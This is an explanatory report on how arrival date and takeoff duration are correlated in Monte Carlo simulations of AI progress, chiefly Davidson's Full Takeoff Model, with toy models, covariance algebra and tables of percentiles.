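# Arrival date and takeoff duration in Monte Carlo simulations of AI progress

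## What the models simulate and how to read their joint output

Forecasters of advanced AI try to estimate when AI will be able to do most of the cognitive work that people now do, and how long the transition, called takeoff, will last. A handful of published computer models estimate both. Here the *arrival date* is the year in which a simulation reaches a named AI milestone, and the *takeoff duration* is the calendar time between two named milestones. Planners care how the two are related because an early arrival might also leave them little time to react.

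### The models

The oldest of these is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. Both milestones therefore concern what AI could do, with enough computing power to run the copies, rather than what firms have actually automated. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the aim is to estimate both the date of full automation and how much earlier the 20% milestone comes. Epoch AI wrote the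 code, ran the simulations and put the model online for anyone to try, accompanied by *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Epoch AI, a research group, later built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues describe in *GATE* (2025). It simulates how AI automation affects the world economy, assuming that a hypothetical planner divides output optimally between consumption and investment. The model tracks the share of labour tasks that AI has automated each year, so a user can see how long automation takes to rise from one share to another. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says the results are conditional forecasts and not its own predictions.

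AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, rests on two separate simulations. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder (SC). This is an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Every run of the second simulation starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027.

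The AI Futures Model, released on 31 December 2025, replaced the earlier pair with one simulation that covers both arrival and takeoff. Takeoff usually runs from the automated coder (AC) milestone to superintelligence, with other milestones in between. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project published the model's latest revision on 16 August 2026.

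Davidson dates arrival at full automation, which is the end of takeoff, whereas the automated coder marks the start of takeoff in the AI Futures Model. If the starting year is fixed, a longer takeoff necessarily makes Davidson's arrival date later, but it does not by itself change the date of the automated coder.

### Effective compute and the research feedback loop

Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all measure progress in effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit of physical computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. If algorithms improve tenfold between 2020 and 2025, one FLOP spent on training in 2025 is worth ten from 2020. Davidson breaks the quantity down as follows:

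effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Studies that *GATE* draws on find that better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a neural network to a given accuracy roughly every 9 to 16 months.

On this scale, a milestone is a threshold. The arrival date is when the largest training run crosses that threshold, or close to then, since some milestones also require enough computing power to run the AI widely. The takeoff duration is roughly the distance between two thresholds divided by the average growth rate between them. Forecasters usually give the distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

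The modellers acknowledge that reducing all AI progress to a single number, effective compute, has drawbacks. The measure does not distinguish between a new algorithm that performs an old task with less compute and one that makes a new task possible. In the August 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project called the idea that one scalar determines capability "increasingly fraught" and switched its website's default display to an index built from benchmark scores.

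The speed of travel is not constant, because AI can do some of the research that improves AI. Better AI takes over more research tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and the next tranche of tasks falls sooner. Most of the models borrow the core of this loop from growth economics. GATE's version for software is

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is software efficiency and I is investment in software research. The constant θ sets how productive research is to begin with, and λ sets how much extra investment helps. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. It follows from the equation that software progress accelerates only while λ times the growth rate of I exceeds φ times the growth rate of S. Human research budgets can win that race for a while. AI changes the terms of it, since better software then brings forth more research effort.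 In GATE this happens by way of the wider economy: automation raises output, and the planner puts part of the gain back into AI.

Davidson's model includes the same route through the economy, but AI also does research directly. If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can move to the other half, which at least doubles research output. AI workers may also outnumber the people they replaced, which raises output further, though the tasks people still do limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess about those bottlenecks, automating half the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight. In his best-guess scenario, the loop as a whole shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5.

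Kokotajlo and Lifland use a simpler method. They estimate how long human researchers working alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divide by a progress multiplier that rises along the way. A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research on algorithms with AI's help achieves as much as five weeks without it. They estimate a multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, even though they put the speedup in coding itself at about 100, because the rest of the research cycle (waiting for experiments to finish, working out what the results mean, choosing the next one) barely gets faster. Both numbers rest largely on judgement, and the gap between them gives a fair indication of how much these bottlenecks limit the overall speedup.

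### One run, one point

Nobody knows the right value for most of these inputs, so a Monte Carlo simulation runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing every input at random from a stated range and computing a result. One input in Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation is the time it takes for the length of coding tasks AI can handle to double. They put the median at 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2.5 and 9 months.

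In a model that simulates arrival and takeoff together, each draw yields one arrival date and one takeoff duration, which can be plotted as a point on a chart. Davidson's chart plots 10,000 runs, with the first year AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks on the horizontal axis and the number of years since it could readily automate 20% of them on the vertical axis. The points together form the *joint distribution*. The AI 2027 simulations cannot produce one because their takeoff runs all share a single arrival date. A single GATE trajectory, run on inputs the user chooses, doesn't produce one either because it is only one point.

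The scatter in such a cloud comes from the modeller's uncertainty, so a pattern in it need not be causal. If early arrivals tend to go with short takeoffs, someone who accepts the model and learns that AI has arrived early should expect a short takeoff. But delaying AI by two years wouldn't necessarily lengthen the takeoff, because the effect would depend on how the delay came about.

In this report, a *positive correlation* means that later arrival goes with longer takeoff. Davidson labels his results "takeoff speed" but gives them in years, so a larger number means a slower takeoff.

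Modellers often publish their results as two lists of percentiles, one for arrival and one for duration. Readers can't tell from these lists whether arrival and duration are correlated, because each list is sorted separately and no longer shows which duration belonged to which arrival date. The table shows three ways to pair six invented runs, which arrive in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2090, with durations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30 years.

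| Durations in order of arrival (years) | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Median duration, three earliest arrivals | Median duration, three latest arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 5 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 30 | 0.97 | −0.14 | 4 | 2 |
| 30, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −0.37 | −1.00 | 5 | 2 |

All three rows would give exactly the same two percentile lists. Pairing the 10th percentile of arrival with the 10th percentile of duration may therefore describe a fast, early scenario that occurs in no run. Davidson gives a similar warning about his tables of hardware and software growth, where the median for one quantity will generally come from a different run than the median for the other. His lists for arrival and takeoff also cover different sets of runs, because the takeoff figures leave out every run that fails to reach full automation by 2100, which is more than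 a tenth of them.

Keeping each run's arrival date and takeoff duration together also lets a forecaster revise one and update the other to match. Halstead did this in the AI Futures Project's August 2026 revision. He thought the model was too confident about when the automated coder would arrive, so he reweighted whole runs by arrival date. Apart from some separate adjustments, each run kept its own takeoff, so his forecast for the later milestones reflected whatever link the simulation contained between arrival and takeoff.

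### Measuring the link

The most familiar measure is the Pearson correlation, which captures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For arrival dates A and durations D it is

r = cov(A, D) / (σ_A × σ_D)

where the covariance, cov, is the average product of each run's two distances from the mean, and σ is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1. Because it multiplies distances from the mean, a run far out on both counts can swamp all the others. This is what happens in the second row of the table. Among the first five runs a later arrival always brings a shorter takeoff, yet the single run that arrives in 2090 and takes 30 years lifts the Pearson correlation to 0.97.

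Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula after replacing each value with its place in the order. The earliest arrival becomes 1, the next becomes 2, and likewise for the durations. The 30-year takeoff then counts only as sixth out of six, and the correlation in the second row falls to −0.14.

Rank correlation suits these models because their outputs have very long tails. In Davidson's simulation, the median takeoff lasts about 3 years and the 99th percentile is 28 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median run reaches superintelligence about a year after the superhuman coder, but at least a tenth of runs take until after 2100. A Pearson correlation over data like these would depend heavily on a few extreme runs, where the models are least believable. Ranks also stay the same whether one measures takeoff in years or in logarithms of years. But ranks cannot recover runs that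 a modeller has cut off at 2100, so a rank correlation over the remaining runs describes only arrivals before 2100.

A single coefficient averages over all the runs, but someone preparing for an early arrival mostly needs to know about the runs where arrival is early. A *conditional comparison* selects the runs that meet some condition, such as an automated coder before 2030, and compares their takeoff durations with those of later arrivals or of all runs. The last two columns of the table do this with medians. The results are in years or probabilities, which are easier to act on than a coefficient. They can change with the choice of cut-off, and a narrow window may contain too few runs to trust, so a conditional figure is of little use without the cut-off and the number of runs behind it.

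## How shared inputs create a correlation: a worked example

Arrival date and takeoff duration will usually be correlated because each run computes both from the same inputs. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2011), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), states the general rule that when a calculation has several results, they are "generally mutually correlated because they depend on common input quantities". The rule does not specify whether the correlation is positive or negative, but a toy model with three inputs shows what determines this. The model is this report's own illustration, as is any arithmetic below without a named source, and its numbers are not forecasts.

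The first input, R, is the number of OOMs between today's largest training run and the *training requirement*, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. G is the last stretch of that distance, from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. Davidson calls this stretch the *effective FLOP gap*. The speed of progress, v, is in OOMs a year. Then

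years until full automation = R / v

years of takeoff = G / v

With R = 8, G = 4 and v = 0.5, full automation arrives in 16 years, and takeoff takes up the last 8. The values of G and v come from Davidson's simplest estimate of takeoff, which ignores AI's own contribution to research. The toy model also assumes there is enough computing power to run each new AI widely as soon as it exists, a simplification Davidson found acceptable.

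### Changing one input at a time

If progress is twice as fast throughout, at 1 OOM a year, full automation arrives in 8 years and takeoff lasts 4. Both times halve, so the correlation is positive. If speed were the only uncertain input, takeoff would always last half as long as the wait for full automation, and the correlation would be exactly 1. Any input that speeds up progress both before and during takeoff shortens both times, such as Davidson's parameter for how much better software gets with each doubling of research spending.

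If the speed is 0.5 again but R rises to 12, full automation takes 24 years instead of 16. Takeoff still lasts 8 years, because all of the extra distance comes before it starts and progress crosses the same gap at the same speed. At a constant speed, then, even large uncertainty about the training requirement creates no correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration.

Davidson doesn't expect a constant speed, though. For a while, companies can quickly enlarge their biggest training runs by giving them a growing share of the world's AI chips. He estimates that once that share stops growing, progress falls from about 0.7 to about 0.4 OOMs a year, not counting any help from AI. A speed of 1 for the first eight years and 0.5 afterwards roughly approximates this slowdown. With R = 8, full automation then arrives in year 8 after a 4-year takeoff. With R = 12, it arrives in year 16 after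 an 8-year takeoff, because the whole takeoff happens at the slower speed. Varying the training requirement now produces a positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, even though the gap is the same.

A later arrival means a longer takeoff only when R is between 8 and 12, where the slowdown comes partway through takeoff. Takeoff lasts 4 years for any R between 4 and 8, and 8 years for any R above 12. A single correlation coefficient over all the runs would not show this. The link reverses if progress speeds up over time. With a speed of 0.5 for eight years and 1 afterwards, raising R from 6 to 8 moves full automation from year 10 to year 12 and shortens takeoff from 6 years to 4.

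If R stays the same, widening the gap brings AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks closer to the present without moving full automation further away. That AI can help with research, so suppose progress runs at 0.5 OOMs per year before the gap and 1 OOM per year inside it. With R = 8 and a gap of 2, the first 6 OOMs take 12 years and the last 2 take 2 years, so full automation arrives in year 14. With a gap of 4, the slow part takes 8 years and the fast part takes 4, so it arrives in year 12. Takeoff is two years longer and full automation comes two years sooner because two more OOMs are covered at the faster speed. Varying only the gap therefore creates a negative correlation between takeoff duration and arrival date.

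Davidson's full model behaves the same way. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post that accompanied his report, he finds that making takeoff two years shorter, with the difficulty of full automation held fixed, delays full automation by three years. In the toy model, each year taken off takeoff delays arrival by

(speed inside the gap / speed before it) − 1

years. Davidson's ratio of three to two therefore implies that progress is 2.5 times as fast inside the gap, which is about how much AI automation shortens takeoff in his best-guess scenario. Such close agreement is probably partly luck. In the full model progress accelerates gradually, and AI may have taken over a good deal of AI research before it can do 20% of the tasks in the wider economy.

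### When several inputs are uncertain

A real simulation varies all its inputs at once. The simplest case draws R, G and v independently and keeps v constant within each run. Arrival is then R/v and takeoff is G/v, so they share a denominator. Karl Pearson worked out the effect of a shared denominator in 1897. If x, y and z are unrelated and have the same standard deviation relative to their means, x/z and y/z still have a correlation of about 0.5, as *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) explains. By Pearson's approximation, the correlation rises to about 0.8 if the speed's relative uncertainty is twice that of each distance, and falls to about 0.2 if it is half.

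Pearson called this kind of correlation spurious, because a researcher could mistake it for a relationship between x and y. Similarly, a correlation of 0.5 between arrival and takeoff is no evidence that a high training requirement goes with a wide gap. But a forecaster wants to know about the durations themselves, and those are related in this model. If full automation arrives early, progress has probably been fast, and fast progress also shortens takeoff.

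To get inputs that pull in opposite directions, let progress be twice as fast inside the gap as before it. The starting values are R = 8, G = 4 and a speed before the gap of 0.5, so full automation arrives in year 12 after a 4-year takeoff. When the inputs are independent, the covariance of arrival and takeoff is approximately a sum with one term for each input:

covariance ≈ sum of (effect on arrival × effect on takeoff)

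where each effect is the change in years when that input rises by one standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation of the speed before the gap is 0.1. Raising it by that much brings arrival forward by about 2.4 years and shortens takeoff by about 0.8, so speed contributes 2.4 × 0.8 = 1.92. If the standard deviation of the gap is 1 OOM, a rise of that size lengthens takeoff by a year and brings arrival forward by a year, which contributes −1. The training requirement contributes nothing, since it has no effect on takeoff here. The total is +0.92.

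Halving the uncertainty about speed halves each of its two effects, so its contribution drops to 0.48 and the total becomes −0.52. The correlation has switched sign only because the modeller became more confident about one input, even though nothing about how AI progress works has changed.

Uncertainty about the training requirement, R, still weakens the correlation, because it spreads out the arrival dates. In the calculation that gave +0.92, the correlation is about 0.28 if R is known exactly and about 0.15 if R has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. A weak correlation may therefore mean only that some other input has a large effect on the arrival date.

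The sum treats every effect as linear, which is reasonable for small changes but poor for large ones. The ranges in AI forecasts are wide, and OIML recommends Monte Carlo simulation when a linear approximation is inadequate. The sum still helps explain why a simulation produced a positive or negative correlation.

### Correlations between the inputs

Modellers who think a high training requirement makes a wide gap more likely can have the simulation draw the two inputs together instead of independently. The covariance formula in *Extension to several output quantities* then adds terms for pairs of inputs. Each term is the effect of one input on arrival, times the effect of the other on takeoff, times the correlation between the two inputs.

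A moderate correlation between R and the gap, G, can outweigh every other contribution to the covariance. In the table, R has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, and a rise of that size delays arrival by 4 years. G has a standard deviation of 1 OOM throughout, so a correlation of 0.5 between R and G adds 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2 to the covariance.

| Standard deviation of speed | Correlation between R and G | From speed | From the gap | From the R–G correlation | Total covariance | Correlation of arrival and takeoff |
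|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | +1.92 | −1 | 0 | +0.92 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.48 | −1 | 0 | −0.52 | −0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.48 | −1 | +2 | +1.48 | 0.36 |

The bottom row also shows how two of Davidson's claims can both be true. He writes that takeoff will be faster if full automation is easier to develop, and that for a given difficulty, a slower takeoff means earlier arrival. Among runs with the same R, the covariance in the bottom row is −0.27, so long takeoffs tend to go with early arrivals. Differences in R between runs contribute +1.75, because a higher R delays arrival and tends to come with a wider gap. The two parts add up to +1.48, so long takeoffs tend to go with late arrivals overall, but someone who already knew the training requirement should expect the opposite.

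Davidson's simulation has a correlation of this kind between the training requirement and the gap. It also makes AI investment tend to grow faster when the training requirement is lower. In the toy model, this also makes early arrival tend to go with a short takeoff, since a low R and a high speed both bring arrival forward, and the high speed shortens takeoff. Davidson also assumes that if spending grows quickly in one area of AI, it will probably grow quickly in the others. This raises the variance of speed, which is the sum of several growth rates, because their errors cancel less when they rise and fall together. If three equally uncertain growth rates always moved together, the variance of their sum would be three times as large as if they were independent, and so would speed's positive contribution to the covariance.

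All three assumptions therefore push the toy model towards a positive correlation. They may well be sensible, but the modeller put in the part of the output correlation that comes from them.

A limit on the inputs can have the same effect even if the modeller specifies no correlation. If AI cannot yet perform 20% of cognitive tasks, the whole gap still lies ahead, so G cannot be larger than R. In this example, speed is constant at 0.5, R is either 4 or 12, and G is 2, 4, 6 or 8 with equal probability. When R is 12, all four gaps are possible and the average takeoff is 10 years. When R is 4, the two widest gaps are impossible and the average takeoff is 6 years. Without the limit, takeoff duration would not depend on R. A simulation that discards impossible draws therefore gives early arrivals shorter takeoffs, in addition to any effect of its equations.

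### Dating arrival at the end of takeoff

Dating arrival at full automation, the end of takeoff, also affects the correlation. Write S for the date takeoff starts, E for the date it ends and D for its duration. Since E = S + D,

Cov(E, D) = Cov(S + D, D) = Cov(S, D) + Cov(D, D)

and because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance,

Cov(E, D) = Cov(S, D) + Var(D)

Measuring arrival at the end of takeoff rather than the start raises its covariance with duration by the variance of duration, which is positive unless every run has the same duration.

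The same algebra appears in medical research. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) discuss recovery from stroke, measured as a later score minus an initial one. If the two scores were unrelated and had equal variance, recovery would still have a correlation of −0.71 with the initial score. They conclude that zero is the wrong value to test an observed correlation against.

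For takeoff, the corresponding benchmark is the correlation between end date and duration when start date and duration are unrelated:

σ_D / √(σ_S² + σ_D²)

The correlation is 0.71 if the start date and the duration are equally uncertain. It is 0.32 if the start date is three times as uncertain, which is a more likely ratio when arrival dates span decades and most takeoffs last a few years. A published correlation of 0.3 with the end date could therefore result entirely from how the modeller dated arrival.

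The next table gives the sign of the correlation that each kind of input creates, for both ways of dating arrival. Years count from the present, and arrows show the effect of changing the input. R is 8 and G is 4 unless the row gives other values.

| Input that changes | Start of takeoff | End of takeoff | Duration | Link with start date | Link with end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed throughout, 0.5 → 1 | 8 → 4 | 16 → 8 | 8 → 4 | Positive | Positive |
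| R, 8 → 12, constant speed of 0.5 | 8 → 16 | 16 → 24 | 8 → 8 | None | None |
| R, 8 → 12, progress slows after year 8 | 4 → 8 | 8 → 16 | 4 → 8 | Positive | Positive |
| R, 6 → 8, progress speeds up after year 8 | 4 → 8 | 10 → 12 | 6 → 4 | Negative | Negative |
| G, 2 → 4, speed 0.5 before the gap and 1 inside | 12 → 8 | 14 → 12 | 2 → 4 | Negative | Negative |
| G, 2 → 4, constant speed of 0.5 | 12 → 8 | 16 → 16 | 4 → 8 | Negative | None |
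| G, 2 → 4, speed 1 before the gap and 0.5 inside | 6 → 4 | 10 → 12 | 4 → 8 | Negative | Positive |
| Speed inside the gap only, 0.5 → 1 | 8 → 8 | 16 → 12 | 8 → 4 | None | Positive |

Speed inside the gap is probably the most important entry, because it represents how much AI helps with research once takeoff begins, and forecasters disagree a lot about that. Their uncertainty about it produces a positive correlation if arrival is dated at full automation, as on Davidson's chart. The correlation is absent if arrival is dated at the start of takeoff, as when the AI Futures Model counts takeoff from the automated coder, because an input that matters only after takeoff starts can't change when it starts.

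Someone who sees takeoff beginning and wants to know how long it will last needs the correlation between duration and start date. A modeller who has kept the duration and end date of every run can subtract each duration from its end date to get the start date, then correlate the start dates with the durations. This also works for rank correlations, which the covariance identity doesn't cover. But if the simulation drops runs that finish after 2100, late takeoffs will still look faster than they are in the full set of runs. A takeoff that starts in 2090 would count only if it lasted ten years or less, while one that starts in 2040 could last up to sixty.

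## The Full Takeoff Model: 10,000 runs and the inputs behind them

In the forecasts Davidson published in June 2023, the median simulation run reached full automation in 2043. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and updating his model to reflect this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

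The project gives no new takeoff duration to go with the new date, but the same change should shorten takeoff too. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years, although most measurements in particular areas of AI suggested one to two years. He estimated that assuming faster doubling would shorten the predicted takeoff and bring the predicted arrival of AGI forward by two to five years. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

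The simulation is still informative about how arrival date and takeoff duration are related. Davidson explained why some inputs move the two in the same direction while another moves them in opposite directions.

### One time step

At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. It then checks whether the world has enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who do those tasks. The world nearly always has enough, and according to the footnotes Open Philanthropy published with the report, this check affects takeoff by less than a year.

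Automation then raises output. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three have a form that economists call CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", which describes how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. In a simplified version without machinery, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least

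1 / (1 − x)

because people move to the tasks that remain. With unlimited AI workers, it multiplies output by

1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ sets how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything else up. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64, so most of the acceleration comes late in takeoff. The full model dampens these gains by reserving some tasks for machinery, which neither people nor AI can replace. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of machinery.

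Davidson assumes that the world "wakes up" to AI's economic potential once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, though one of his footnotes gives 3%. From then on, human labour and equipment for hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour in software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. World spending on computation for AI doubles roughly every three years. The share of the world's AI chips that companies use for a single training run also grows quickly until it reaches a cap.

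In the model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields roughly 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Hardware responds slowly to faster spending growth because the cumulative total includes all past spending. If growth in annual spending suddenly rose from 5% to 17%, the total's growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10%. Extra human spending on chip research therefore can't contribute much to a takeoff that lasts only a year or two.

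AI's contribution multiplies the human one. If rising investment doubles the input to hardware research and automation doubles it again, the total is four times as large. When economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster. The model then recalculates effective compute from the new values, and the next step begins.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI's help makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, and his footnotes contain a short derivation that gives the same figure. Let x fall from 1 to 0 as AI takes over tasks, so that takeoff starts at x = 0.8. Suppose progress has a speed of 1 without AI's help and 1/x with it. Takeoff would last 0.8 units of time without help and

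0.8² / 2 = 0.32

units with it, which is 2.5 times shorter. The ratio doesn't depend on the width of the effective FLOP gap, so in this simple version a gap twice as wide still takes twice as long to cross.

### The training requirement and the gap

Davidson took his training requirement from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors*, which estimated the computation needed to train very capable AI from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. His median requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, more than 11 orders of magnitude above the largest training run he mentions, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

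He had less evidence for the size of the gap. His best guess is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as its predecessor GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which makes the gap about 5 OOMs. The relationship between brain size and IQ in humans suggests only 1 or 2. Practical difficulties in automating part of a job would narrow the gap, since AI would have to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it could take over any of it. The gap would be wider than 5 OOMs if the hardest tasks require training on work that takes months, and the easier ones only on work that takes seconds.

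A reviewer of the draft objected to this use of the evidence in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer argues that the gap runs from tasks that are easy for AI to tasks that are hard for it, so the difference in computation between a weak Go player and a strong one matters little. The reviewer adds that several of Davidson's figures are lower bounds, which should be combined by taking the highest, and that Davidson appears to average them with the rest. The point about lower bounds seems right, and it implies a gap wider than 4 OOMs. In Davidson's model, a wider gap would mean a slower takeoff and, for a given training requirement, an earlier AGI.

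The requirement sets the threshold for 100% of tasks, and the gap sets how far below it the 20% threshold lies. The model's code spaces the other thresholds in proportion to the gap, including those below 20%, and AI automates its first tasks one and a half gaps below full automation. The table shows the effective compute needed at each level for Davidson's best guess, for a narrower gap, and for a higher requirement with the 20% threshold unchanged.

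| Tasks AI can perform | Requirement 10^36, gap of 4 OOMs | Requirement 10^36, gap of 2 OOMs | Requirement 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tasks | 10^30 | 10^33 | 10^28.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^33.3 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^33.6 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^34 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^34.9 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^36 | 10^39 |

In the last column, raising the effective compute needed for the hardest tasks to a thousand times Davidson's best guess also makes the easiest tasks about 30 times easier, so wake-up, at 6% of tasks, comes sooner. There is no obvious reason for the two to be linked in the real world, and the link looks like a by-product of how the code spaces the thresholds.

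### Drawing the inputs

For each of the 10,000 runs, the simulation draws nearly every input from a range between a "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, and an "aggressive" one, which makes it faster. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and Davidson's best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Each half is log-uniform, so in a half that ran from 1 to 100, a value between 1 and 10 would be as likely as one between 10 and 100. If the gap ranged from 1 to 8 OOMs with a best guess of 4, for example, half the draws would be spread evenly from 1 to 4 OOMs and the other half evenly from 4 to 8.

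The instructions for the model's code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, describe the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside the range. Davidson writes in his footnotes that none fall outside it. The footnotes are probably the better guide to the published results, since they describe those runs specifically.

The training requirement is the exception to this procedure, because it comes from Cotra's distribution. Davidson raised the requirement by 1 OOM because Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", a lower bar than AGI. He also cut the probability that training would take more computation than evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

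Davidson assumed a strong correlation between investment growth in different areas of AI, and medium correlations between the training requirement for AGI and two other inputs, the gap between that requirement and the one for AI that can do 20% of tasks, and investment growth. He reasoned that if AGI needs some very expensive kind of training, AI that can do 20% of tasks may well manage without it, so a high requirement makes a wide gap more likely. If the requirement is low, investment starts from a lower base when it matters and can grow faster. The code implements the correlations as rank correlations between groups of inputs.

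Some combinations of inputs implied that AI in 2023 could do far more than it actually could. Whenever a draw implied that AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development, the simulation kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs. Davidson kept the requirement because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution to reflect that transformative AI did not seem close, so redrawing it would have counted that evidence twice.

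Redrawing lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, and the thresholds in the table suggest that it most affects runs with a low AGI requirement. AI automates its first tasks one and a half gaps below the requirement, and that point must be above the largest existing training run, or only just short of it. The gap can therefore be at most about two-thirds of the distance from that training run to the requirement. This allows gaps of up to roughly 7.7 OOMs if the requirement is 10^36 FLOP, but only 4.3 if it is 10^31 and 2.3 if it is 10^28. Removing the wide gaps from runs with a low requirement adds to the correlation that Davidson imposed.

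The narrower gaps shorten the median takeoff to about 4 years, from 5 in the best-guess scenario. The simulation also allows for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens the median further, to about 3 years.

### Results with a high and a low training requirement

Davidson knew that many people would find a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP too high, so he ran the simulation again with a median of about 10^31. The table gives the percentiles for both, with takeoff duration measured by tasks in the general economy.

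| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 10^36 | Takeoff (years) | Full automation, median requirement 10^31 | Takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 2024.8 | 0.2 |
| 10th | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |
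| 99th | 2100 or later | 28 | 2100 or later | 20 |

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians for the main simulation, 2045 and 3.6 years, perhaps because they come from another version of the model.

These two simulations are the clearest published quantitative evidence of how arrival date and takeoff duration move together. Lowering the median training requirement by 5 OOMs brings the median arrival forward by almost ten years, shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7, and halves the 90th percentile of takeoff. But the comparison shows only the effect of changing the training requirement and whatever the simulation ties to it. It doesn't show how closely arrival and takeoff are related within either simulation, where every other input varies too.

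The effect is much weaker when Davidson measures takeoff by tasks in AI hardware and software research instead of the general economy. The lower requirement then shortens the median only from 4.3 years to 3.7. The 20th percentile stays at 2.2 years, and the 10th rises from 1.6 to 1.7. So when AGI is easier to build, the fastest research takeoffs happen sooner but take about as long.

The measures differ partly because they start at different points. In runs where AI research is easy to automate, AI is already doing most of it by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the general economy, so the economy-wide takeoff is fast from the start. The research takeoff begins earlier and includes the slower progress before that point. A shortage of computing power may also contribute. Davidson notes that if AGI needed less than about 10^28 FLOP to train, the world might not be able to run enough copies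 to accelerate research much. His point is about progress after AGI, but the same shortage could also limit how much AI accelerates research before then.

In nearly a tenth of the runs in the low-requirement simulation, AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks before the end of 2026. AI cannot do this in reality, so estimates of takeoff duration made now should exclude those runs. If early arrivals tend to have short takeoffs, excluding them makes the remaining takeoffs slightly longer on average.

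### Two charts and no coefficient

Davidson published a chart of takeoff duration against arrival date and a scatter plot of takeoff duration against the difficulty of developing AGI. He describes the relationship between difficulty and takeoff duration as strong and spends several paragraphs on the reasons for it, but he presents the arrival chart with little more than a caption explaining the axes.

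Neither chart comes with a correlation coefficient, and nobody appears to have published one for arrival date and takeoff duration since. The reviewer asked for each input's correlation with takeoff duration and with arrival date across all the Monte Carlo runs. These figures would have shown which inputs matter to both results, but not how closely the two results are related.

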